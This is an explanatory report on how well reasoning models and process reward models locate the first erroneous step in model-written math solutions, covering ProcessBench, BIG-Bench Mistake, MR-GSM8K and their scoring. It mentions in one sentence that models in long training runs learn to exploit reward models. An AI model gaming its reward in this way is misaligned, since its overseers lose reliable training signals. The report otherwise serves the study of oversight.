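# How well reasoning models find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions

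## What it means to find the first wrong step

Finding the first wrong step is a task in which a language model reads a mathematics problem and a solution divided into steps, then names the earliest step that contains an error or reports that every step is right. Language models still make mistakes in mathematics, and people could use a model that reliably found those mistakes to supervise other models or to provide feedback for training them. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with 3,400 model-written solutions. Human experts marked the first error in each solution or recorded that there was none.

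One of the 3,400 is a trigonometry exercise in which the task is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution was written by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and its steps are numbered from 0. Step 0 states that cosine repeats every 360°. Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° to get cos 208°, which is right. Step 2 turns cos 208° into cos(−28°) using the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the two values do differ in sign: cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) is about +0.88. Step 3 uses the fact that cosine is an even function to replace cos(−28°) with cos 28°, which leads to a wrong answer. The right answer is 152, because cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°). The first error is in step 2, so the checker should answer 2.

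The input is a problem P and a solution S = {s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁}, where each s is one step, in practice one paragraph of text. The output is an index i, which is −1 if all the steps are right and otherwise gives the position of the earliest wrong step, from 0 to n − 1. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as wrong if it contained false calculations or misapplied formulas, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, or lacked conditions or justifications that the solution needs, and to use their expertise to judge other errors.

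The task stops at the first error because it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as correct. Step 3 of the cosine solution, for example, correctly uses cos(−28°) = cos 28°, but applies it to a quantity that should never have appeared. Annotators could argue for either label, and the ProcessBench task doesn't require them to choose. In the earlier *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) labelled each step by whether the solution so far was correct, so everything after the first major mistake counted as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave no feedback beyond the first incorrect step, partly to keep the cost of labelling down. They also observed that without an answer key, judging a whole solution is the same job as finding its first mistake, since the reader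 has to continue until they find a mistake or reach the end. Because the task stops at the first error, a checker gets no credit for finding a second, independent one.

### Trained checkers and prompted ones

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that its makers have trained on step labels, so that it gives each step of a solution a score. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores the solution as a whole, and its training labels usually record only whether the final answer matched the answer key. In the notation above, the definitions in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) come to this:

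- ORM(P, S) = p, the probability that the final answer is correct;
- PRM(P, s₀ … sₜ₋₁, sₜ) = pₜ, the probability that step t is correct, given the problem and the steps before it.

An ORM of this form gives the whole solution a single score, which doesn't show where an error is. A PRM scores every step, and the first step that scores below a chosen cutoff is taken as the first wrong one. The original design, called discriminative, outputs the score directly. A generative PRM first writes a critique of the step and then uses it to score the step, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025).

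The alternative to a PRM is a prompted judge, a general language model not trained for this task. It receives the problem, the solution, and an instruction, which can be ordinary prose, to give the index of the first wrong step. Under one prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the model must check the reasoning even when the final answer is correct and identify the earliest flawed step. The prompt includes a warning that later steps may depend on that error. It also lists random guessing and skipped steps as flaws, so a solution could fail under this prompt but pass under one that covers only false statements.

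A prompted judge answers in words, so it can work through the solution before it gives a number, though how thoroughly it does so depends on the model. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced one such model, o1, and described it as learning to recognise and correct its mistakes and to change approach when the current one fails. OpenAI has since removed o1-mini, the smaller version that ProcessBench covers, from its API. Within months of o1, Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ, an open model that Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, judged clearly inspired by o1. A reasoning judge is a reasoning model used as a prompted judge.

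QwQ-32B-Preview's check of the cosine solution illustrates how such a judge works. It restates the problem, then checks paragraphs 0 and 1 and accepts both. At paragraph 2, it compares the claimed symmetry with several known identities, but none of them settles whether the claim is true. It then tries θ = 30°, which gives √3/2 on the left side and cos 150° = −√3/2 on the right. The identity fails, so QwQ answers 2. It did this without being trained to score steps for this benchmark. A discriminative PRM can't run such a test, because it produces its scores without writing out any work.

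### Where process supervision came from

PRMs grew out of a debate about training that predates reasoning models. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's work, either to train the model or to choose among its answers. Outcome supervision uses only the final answer. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural-language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate complete human solutions. For outcome supervision, they trained it on those of its own solutions that ended in the right number.

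The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time with imitation and 23.5% with outcome supervision, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, annotators found a wrong step in 11.4% of those from the imitating model and 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained one. The annotators disagreed a good deal, and the ranges around these two figures overlap, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A gap also appeared when an ORM selected the solutions, with rates of 4.4% and 12.4% respectively.

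Uesato and colleagues also trained an early PRM. Annotators used a reference solution to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 model solutions. A major mistake was a step that stated something false or that would have to be undone to reach the right answer. Despite the extra labour, this PRM was barely better than an ORM at picking good solutions (14.1% wrong final answers against 14.8%).

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same question with a version of GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Labellers gave a step +1 if it was correct and reasonable, −1 if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and 0 if it was ambiguous, for instance valid but misleading. One problem in the dataset asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000.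 The labeller gave 0 to the model's opening statement that the goal was to find the largest integer dividing both numbers, which is true but makes no progress. The labeller gave −1 to the claim that 200,000 = 2⁹ · 5⁴ (the product is 320,000), and the labelling of that solution ended there.

In choosing much of this material, the team preferred solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best PRM so far, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

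Lightman and colleagues compared the PRM and the ORM using best-of-N. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of its estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so a single bad step could make the score very low. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, but nine at 0.98 and one at 0.1 give 0.08. The PRM's picks had the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems and the ORM's on 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision trains much more reliable reward models than outcome supervision does.

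The paper acknowledges that the ORM in that comparison was trained on a different and much larger set of solutions. It therefore repeats the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and process supervision wins again at every dataset size. This is decent evidence for the claim as the paper frames it, but weaker evidence that PRMs locate errors correctly. Best-of-N measures whether the chosen solution has the right final answer, so a PRM could rank solutions well while blaming the wrong step in the bad ones. A test that asks for the index of the first wrong step measures whether the model can locate the error.

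OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, argued that rewarding steps not only improves accuracy but also trains a model to follow reasoning that people endorse. Rewarding answers, it argued, may reinforce a bad process that happens to succeed. Safety measures often reduce performance, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax in mathematics, meaning that it improved performance, but that it was unknown how far this result would apply in other domains.

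### Why a right answer is not enough

A solution can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning, as an example from Uesato and colleagues shows. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model calculates that he uses 6 a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and answers 12. Because the answer is correct, an outcome label would mark the whole solution as good, including the nonsensical statement about days.

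Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are rare on grade-school problems and common on hard ones. In the ProcessBench data, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. These solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may well do better. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents and facts, reports that 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer, in some cases because the model had relied on memorised knowledge that happened to be right.

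Not all of these flaws invalidate the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 reasoning traces that had a correct answer and an error somewhere. In eight of them, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven had errors in supplementary claims, and seven had slips of calculation or algebra that left the requested conclusion intact. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. The sample is tiny, and annotators disagree most about exploratory passages, but it is a useful check on the percentages above, which count harmless slips together with errors that invalidate the argument. In a proof, where the argument itself is the goal, even two invalid arguments in 24 would matter.

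People can check the steps themselves, but they find it hard. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find mistakes in written solutions, not solve the problems. Even so, they hesitated whenever they were unsure how a problem should be solved, and their work became slower and worse until Zheng, Zhang and colleagues gave them reference solutions. No reference solution exists for a problem that nobody has solved. Researchers call this difficulty scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work approaches or exceeds what their supervisors could do. It affects process supervision with human labels because the labels are only as good as the labeller's understanding of the problem, so a machine that finds the first wrong step would be useful.

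In the ProcessBench comparison, reasoning models used as judges were the best at finding the first wrong step, though they had not been trained on the task. o1-mini averaged 87.9 points out of 100, while the best process reward model (PRM), trained on PRM800K's human labels, averaged 56.5. One interpretation is that training on step labels is unnecessary. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model by having it write 16 responses to each question and rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without judging the steps in between. The team did not use outcome or process reward models when training on reasoning tasks, because models in long training runs learn to exploit them. The model still came to verify and reflect on its work in its chains of thought.

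Uesato and colleagues found a hint of this in 2022, when their ORM's predictions agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect to train a checker's judgement of steps by rewarding only its verdicts on outcomes. But Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the effect may depend on the domain, since in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. That is true on GSM8K, but much less safe to assume on Omni-MATH, where half of the right-answer solutions contained a wrong step. Every checker in the ProcessBench comparison also did worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. Another open question is therefore whether reasoning judges will still succeed as the problems get harder, up to olympiad proofs and beyond, where a reliable checker would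 be most useful and human labels are hardest to get.

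## Tests of error finding before reasoning models

Before reasoning models, language models were poor at finding errors, even ones that a person with no special training could spot. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured this with BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 traces, which are the steps a model writes on its way to an answer. PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, wrote the traces for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues (logical deduction), multistep arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets (a "Dyck language"). The team picked tasks that PaLM 2 often failed and in which mistakes are obvious.

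In one trace, the task is to sort the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity. The first error is in the fourth step, which leaves out hypochlorite and gives the order as credulity, phone, ponderosa. The fifth step puts the missing word back and gives the right answer.

For each task except Dyck languages, the team sampled 300 traces, 255 with wrong final answers and 45 with right ones. At least three annotators read each trace and stopped at the first wrong step, and the majority decided the label. Agreement was almost perfect, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 on every task, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. The 986 Dyck traces vary so little in wording that a program could do most of the labelling. Right answers with faulty reasoning were common on some tasks. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 traces contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45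 with right answers did.

Tyen and colleagues tested five models with three kinds of prompt, each of which included three worked examples. The simplest showed the whole trace and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there was none. The second asked for a yes or no on whether each step was correct, one step at a time, and the first "No" located the error. The third, which used the most compute, also went step by step but asked the model to write out its reasoning before each answer.

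GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.87% overall with the yes-or-no questions. It scored 39.80% with the whole trace and 43.40% with written reasoning. These are plain averages over five tasks, and scores varied widely between tasks. With written reasoning, GPT-4's scores ranged from 10.33% on logical deduction to 90.67% on the shuffled objects.

Asking about every step also raised more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra question gives the model another chance to object. Suppose a model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, independently each time. It will pass a correct trace of five steps about 77% of the time, but a correct trace of 25 steps only 28% of the time. The Dyck traces averaged 24.5 steps, and GPT-4's results on them fit this pattern:

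| Prompt | Correct Dyck traces passed | Flawed Dyck traces with the first error located |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 98.41% | 7.37% |
| Yes or no on each step | 78.57% | 40.81% |
| Written reasoning on each step | 13.79% | 43.91% |

Most of the traces in the dataset contain errors, so false alarms have little effect on the overall score. If half of the Dyck traces had been correct, the score would have been about 29% with written reasoning and about 53% with the whole-trace prompt.

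### Finding an error and correcting it

Earlier attempts to have models correct their own reasoning had often turned right answers into wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues wanted to know whether models were failing to find their mistakes or to fix them, so they tested fixing separately. They gave PaLM 2 Unicorn the labelled location of the first mistake in its own trace. The model kept the steps before the mistake, generated up to eight new versions of the faulty step, took one that differed from the original, and finished the solution from there.

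On the shuffled objects task, restarting from the true error location corrected 43.92% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.39% when restarting from a random step. On Dyck languages, the figures were 18.06% and 5.16%. Across the five tasks, using the true location fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as using a random one, which is good evidence that finding the error was a bottleneck. However, the "can correct" in the paper's title overstates the result, because on every task more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

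The procedure also damaged some right answers, so its value depends on how often the model was already right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled objects task it would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. In simulations where some error locations were wrong, the repairs were still worthwhile on most tasks when about 60–70% of the locations were right, but GPT-4's best overall score at locating errors was below that range.

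The same paper includes an early comparison of a trained checker with a prompted one. The team trained PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, to judge steps on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth. Otter located mistakes better than Unicorn with the whole-trace prompt on four of the five tasks. Compared with Unicorn's best prompt for each task, Otter did better on three tasks and much worse on two, scoring 37.67% against 55.67% on shuffled objects and 6.00% against 38.00% on logical deduction.

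### Marking school mathematics

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The model marks a solution, as a teacher would, instead of writing one. It has to decide whether the solution is right and, if it is wrong, find the first wrong step and explain the error. The dataset has 2,999 solutions by MetaMath-7B, a small model tuned for mathematics, and slightly fewer than half are correct.

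Some of the problems are ordinary GSM8K questions. Others ask for a short computer program as the solution. A third group reverses the question by hiding one of the inputs and supplying the answer. In one of these, Tom gets X car washes a month at $15 each and pays $720 a year, and the solver has to find X. (A year costs 15 · 12 · X = 180X, so X = 4.)

Under the annotation manual, annotators accept redundant steps and treat a step as wrong when it departs from the path to the right answer. That definition is hard to apply to flawed solutions that still reach the right answer, which the annotators also had to mark.

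The benchmark combines the three parts of the task into one number:

MR-Score = w₁ · max(0, MCC) + w₂ · ACC_step + w₃ · ACC_reason

- ACC_step is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the first wrong step.
- ACC_reason is the share in which it names that step and also explains the error correctly.
- MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures the verdicts on whole solutions: MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)). TP counts right solutions that the model passes, TN flawed ones that it rejects, FP flawed ones that it passes, and FN right ones that it rejects.

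MCC runs from −1 to 1, and a model that accepts every solution gets 0, even though about half of its verdicts are correct. WizardMath-7B, for example, accepted 99.3% of the correct solutions but rejected only 0.5% of the flawed ones, and its MCC was 0. Zeng, Chen and colleagues chose the weights to widen the gaps between models' scores, and the published scores fit weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The explanations therefore count for half of the score. GPT-4-Turbo graded them, and its grades matched the experts' on 82% of a sample of 1,668 explanations. It was more likely to accept a bad explanation than to reject a good one.

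Models that solved GSM8K problems about equally well differed widely at marking solutions to them. DeepSeek-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet came close to GPT-4 at solving, but their MR-Scores were 29.8 and 23.5, against 50.5 for GPT-4-Turbo. MetaMath-70B, a specialist in this kind of problem, scored 0.0. The specialist models tended to start solving the problem when asked to mark a solution, so a score near zero may reflect a failure to follow instructions and is weak evidence of whether a model could recognise an error.

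GPT-4-Turbo's own mistakes included both rejecting correct steps and accepting wrong ones. In one problem, a basketball coach spends $112, a baseball coach spends 3x dollars, and the difference is $85. GPT-4-Turbo rejected the solution's correct equation, 112 − 3x = 85, and offered 3x = 112 − 85 as a correction, although the two are equivalent. In another problem, Trinity sells magazines for 11/8 of the $72 she paid for them. GPT-4-Turbo accepted a solution that gave the selling price as $90 instead of $99.

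Worked examples in the prompt could also affect the verdicts. With three examples, two of them correct solutions, most models became more likely to judge any solution correct. Claude 3 Haiku's rejection rate for flawed solutions fell from 51.7% to 8.1%.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues also trained a model for the task. They had GPT-4 plant errors in GSM8K solutions and write a diagnosis of each, then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on about 5,000 flawed solutions and 4,000 correct ones. The resulting model found the first wrong step in 20.79% of the flawed test solutions and judged most of the correct ones to be wrong, for an MR-Score of 10.5. Faulty synthetic labels may partly explain this result, because GPT-4 sometimes changed a step without making it wrong, for instance by rewriting 8/3 as 2⅔.

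### Other subjects and narrower tests

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the marking task to 5,975 solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and coding. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral Medium wrote the solutions, and 40.3% of them were correct. Only 16.2% of the mathematics solutions were correct, so a model that reports errors too readily has fewer chances to mark a correct solution as wrong in mathematics than in the other subjects.

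One of their experiments tested whether models find the first wrong step more often when told that the solution is wrong. On 100 flawed solutions from each subject, the hint raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 14.5% to 34.6% but barely changed GPT-4-Turbo's, which went from 40.9% to 41.6%. Llama often failed to notice that a solution was wrong, whereas GPT-4-Turbo mostly had trouble finding the right step.

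Two other benchmarks from 2024 each tested only part of the task. The step-finding task in MathCheck-GSM, which comes from *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024), uses only wrong solutions, so it can't measure how often models report an error in a correct one. CriticBench has models judge whether a whole answer is correct, but doesn't test whether they can find the wrong step.

### What changed with reasoning models

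The first sign of change on these benchmarks came with OpenAI's o1 models. The ICLR version of *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports MR-Scores of 70.7 for o1-preview and 69.2 for o1-mini, about 20 points above GPT-4-Turbo. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. GPT-4-Turbo rejected 30.5% of the correct solutions, while o1-mini rejected 6.7%. o1-mini also found the first wrong step in 67.6% of the flawed solutions, up from 48.8% for GPT-4-Turbo. But it rejected 95.6% of the flawed solutions, so in more than a quarter of them it detected an error without naming the step that the annotators had marked.

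On *MR-Ben* the gains were less even. o1-preview averaged 58.9 and led in every subject. o1-mini averaged 51.0, against 45.8 for GPT-4o and 43.2 for GPT-4-Turbo, but its lead came mainly from mathematics, physics and chemistry. It scored 68.5 in mathematics, against 44.3 for GPT-4-Turbo, but only 30.7 in logic, against GPT-4-Turbo's 34.1. In biology and medicine it was slightly behind GPT-4o. A reasoning model's skill at checking mathematics therefore may not carry over to other subjects.

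The bracket puzzles from BIG-Bench Mistake stayed hard for longer. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi et al., 2025) used them to replace an older collection's simpler task of closing the brackets. By then, the best models were scoring above 90% on that collection as a whole. A task stayed in the new collection only if both reference models, one of them a reasoning model, scored below 70% on it.

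A year later, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reran all of BIG-Bench Mistake with newer models. The table gives the percentage of traces on which a model correctly named the first error or correctly reported none. Von Recum and colleagues compare the new models with GPT-4's whole-trace scores from 2023. The column beside those scores shows GPT-4's best 2023 result on each task with any of the three prompts.

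| Task | GPT-4, whole trace | GPT-4, best prompt | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 44.3 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 66.9 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 64.3 |

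The rise on Dyck languages is large against either baseline. On other tasks, the choice of baseline matters a lot. On logical deduction, QwQ-32B is 26 points ahead of GPT-4's whole-trace score but slightly behind its best score. Picking the best prompt for each task after seeing the results favors GPT-4, so a fair baseline is probably somewhere between the two columns.

Word sorting is the exception. The highest score on it in the rerun was only 64.3%, from OpenAI's o3, even though the human annotators had an agreement of 0.979. Von Recum and colleagues don't explain this. The models and the annotators may have applied different standards for what counts as a mistake. The annotators worked from written guidelines, while the reasoning models got no worked examples. A reader without guidance might well not count dropping "hypochlorite" as a mistake, since the word comes back one line later.

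The labels may also limit the scores on arithmetic, where eight reasoning models of very different sizes all scored between 89.4% and 91.4%. In that set, 255 traces have wrong answers, but the annotators found a mistake in only 238 traces, so at least 17 wrong answers have no labelled mistake. A checker that marked a step as wrong in each of those 17 traces would lose almost six percentage points.

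Reasoning training doesn't account for all of the improvement since 2023. Qwen3-30B comes in a non-reasoning version, Instruct, and a reasoning version, Thinking. The two are nearly level on arithmetic and on the shuffled objects, and both score far above GPT-4's whole-trace results there, so the progress on those two tasks must have come largely from something else. On the other three tasks the Thinking version is well ahead, by 48 points on word sorting. Another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, scored below GPT-4's whole-trace results on two tasks, with 25.0% on logical deduction and 29.2% on word sorting.

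## How ProcessBench was built and how it is scored

The earlier benchmarks mostly used puzzles and school-level problems. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, wanted harder problems, along with solutions containing mistakes that models had made naturally. They drew on the test sets of four public collections, taking 400 cases from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two consist of olympiad-level problems.

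Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. They ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Only the eight most accurate models wrote solutions for the two olympiad sets. Overall, Qwen models wrote 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions.

Models usually put a blank line between steps, but not consistently. Some of the solutions were broken into short fragments, while others ran several deductions together in one paragraph. These breaks affect the correct answer to the task, which is a paragraph number. If steps 1 and 2 of the cosine solution had been a single paragraph, the first error would have been in step 1, even though the mathematics was the same. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model also altered the text in fewer than 0.5%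 of cases. The team removed solutions whose final answers had changed, but smaller alterations may remain.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also compared the final answers with the reference answers, so that the team could include equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The finished GSM8K set has 200 of each, and each of the other sets has 500.

In one GSM8K case, Sue's neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos in her yard on Friday. On Saturday they take back a third of them, paint those white and return them, and on Sunday they add 18 more pink ones. The task is to find how many more pink flamingos than white ones Sue then has. In step 1, the solution correctly finds 12 pink and 6 white flamingos on Saturday, but then adds the two numbers and gives the total, 18, as the number of pink ones. The arithmetic in steps 2 and 3 is correct but uses that figure, so the solution reaches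 30 instead of 24. The label is 1 because the first error is in step 1. Zheng and colleagues prompt a judge to critique the solution paragraph by paragraph.

### Annotation and disagreement

Three experts marked each solution, using the reference solution as a guide. If all three chose the same index, it became the label. Otherwise the team added a fourth annotator and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, as in a 2–2–1 split, the team discarded the solution. It also discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find, which made up under 1% of the total. In all, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions.

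| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| Correct solutions | 193 | 406 | 339 | 241 |
| First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three annotators agreed, correct solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Label needed five annotators, flawed solutions | 12.1% | 16.2% | 23.1% | 26.6% |

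Annotators agree less often as the problems get harder, and much less often on flawed solutions than on correct ones. Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because annotators can agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about which paragraph contains the first error. For a correct solution, they only have to agree that nothing is wrong.

The percentages also cover only the solutions that the team kept. Across all four sets, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of those. If the team discarded 30% of the original solutions, the first three agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they marked.

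### Right answers with wrong steps

Every solution with a wrong final answer in ProcessBench has a labelled error. Many of the solutions with right answers have one too:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a right answer | 200 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, solutions with a wrong step | 7 | 94 | 161 | 259 |
| Share | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

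The share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model stood out as much worse than the rest.

If a model were trained by rewarding right answers, these shares of the rewards would go to flawed solutions. The share is small on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH about half of the rewards would reinforce a solution with a wrong step. Comparing answers with a key would catch 500 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions and miss the other 259, some of which probably contain only harmless slips.

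Other checks have found flawed reasoning behind right answers at very different rates. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human reviewers examined 117 right answers to olympiad-type problems and judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of them. None of the 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had sound reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Claude judged 26.28% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses with right answers to be flawed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports errors in 24 (about 16%) of the 154 physics solutions in which frontier models reached the right answer.

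*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest figure. It trained a checker model to find the first error in summarised solutions and ran it on 674,000 mathematics entries from a training dataset. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had written the solutions, and the dataset's makers had checked only the final answers. The checker flagged 53,700 entries as flawed in at least six of eight runs. Human experts agreed with 88% of a sample of 50 flags, which gives an estimate that 7.0% of all entries were flawed. That is a minimum, because the checker presumably missed some errors. These studies used different problems, models and standards of rigour, so they don't show whether the rate is falling as models improve.

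### The F1 score

ProcessBench has two accuracies for each set. Error accuracy is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the first wrong step, and correct accuracy is the share of correct solutions for which it answers −1. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × error accuracy × correct accuracy / (error accuracy + correct accuracy)

On Omni-MATH, o1-mini had an error accuracy of 74.8 and a correct accuracy of 91.7, so its F1 was 2 × 74.8 × 91.7 / 166.5 = 82.4.

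A checker that passes every solution has a correct accuracy of 100 and an error accuracy of 0, so its F1 is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. A checker that finds fault with every solution also has an F1 of 0, even if it always identifies the right step in the flawed ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a PRM that came close to the first case. It passed 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The average of those figures is 49.5, but the F1 is 7.7.

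The name F1 is confusing here because it normally means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Unlike the ProcessBench score, precision depends on the proportion of flawed solutions in the test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the ProcessBench formula for a later benchmark and calls it "Balanced F1" to avoid the confusion. Wu, Kong and colleagues calculate F1 on ProcessBench from precision and recall, so their figures aren't comparable with the original ones.

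The overall ProcessBench score is the plain average of the four F1 scores, so the 400 GSM8K cases count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH. Small differences between checkers mean little. For example, the Omni-MATH set has 241 correct solutions, so an accuracy of 91.7% on them has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points.

A checker also loses as many points for naming the wrong step as for missing an error. Wu, Kong and colleagues separated these two mistakes for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which gave exactly the labelled answer in 84.7% of ProcessBench cases. Its accuracy rose to 90.4% when they also accepted a step next to the labelled one, and to 96.2% when they accepted any step in a flawed solution. About three quarters of its lost points therefore came from naming the wrong step in solutions it had correctly judged to be flawed.

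### What guessing would score

Suppose a checker chooses at random between −1 and the n steps of a solution, with every option equally likely. It will be right 1/(n + 1) of the time. The flawed Omni-MATH solutions average 8.6 steps and the correct ones 7.4, so its error accuracy would be about 1/9.6 = 10.4% and its correct accuracy about 1/8.4 = 11.9%. That gives an F1 of about 11. The same calculation gives 16 on GSM8K, 14 on MATH and 10 on OlympiadBench, for an overall score of about 13. (The exact figures would be slightly higher, because short solutions are easier to guess and the calculation uses average lengths.)

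A better guessing strategy doesn't help much. In the olympiad sets, many of the first errors fall in steps 1 to 5, so a guesser could choose at random among −1 and those five steps. Even if every first error fell in those steps, this strategy would score only 16.7.

Pandit and colleagues instead take 50 as the score for random guessing, assuming that a guesser would be right on half of the flawed solutions and half of the correct ones. That baseline is fair for a yes-or-no verdict but much too high for naming a step. Solutions in Hard2Verify average 9.3 steps, so choosing at random would score about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe one PRM's score of 37.3 as significantly below random guessing, but it is nearly four times the score expected from choosing at random.

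### From a PRM's scores to an index

Some PRMs classify each step as right or wrong. Others give each step a score, and the predicted index then depends on the threshold the tester chooses. Suppose steps 0 to 3 score 0.97, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the predicted index is 2, because step 2 is the first to score below the threshold. A threshold of 0.95 gives 1, and a threshold of 0.3 gives −1 because no step scores below it.

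Two of the PRMs in the original comparison, both from Skywork, needed a threshold. Zheng and colleagues chose the value that gave each one its highest F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the other three sets. This favours these two PRMs on GSM8K, because the team tuned their thresholds on the test cases. It could disadvantage them on harder problems, where a model's scores for good and bad steps may shift.

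With the best possible threshold for each set, the larger Skywork model's F1 rose from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. A badly placed threshold therefore explains only a small part of its low scores on olympiad problems.

### How reliable the labels are

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labeled error locations may be wrong, especially in the olympiad sets. No one appears to have published an independent audit of the labels, so the best evidence of their accuracy is indirect.

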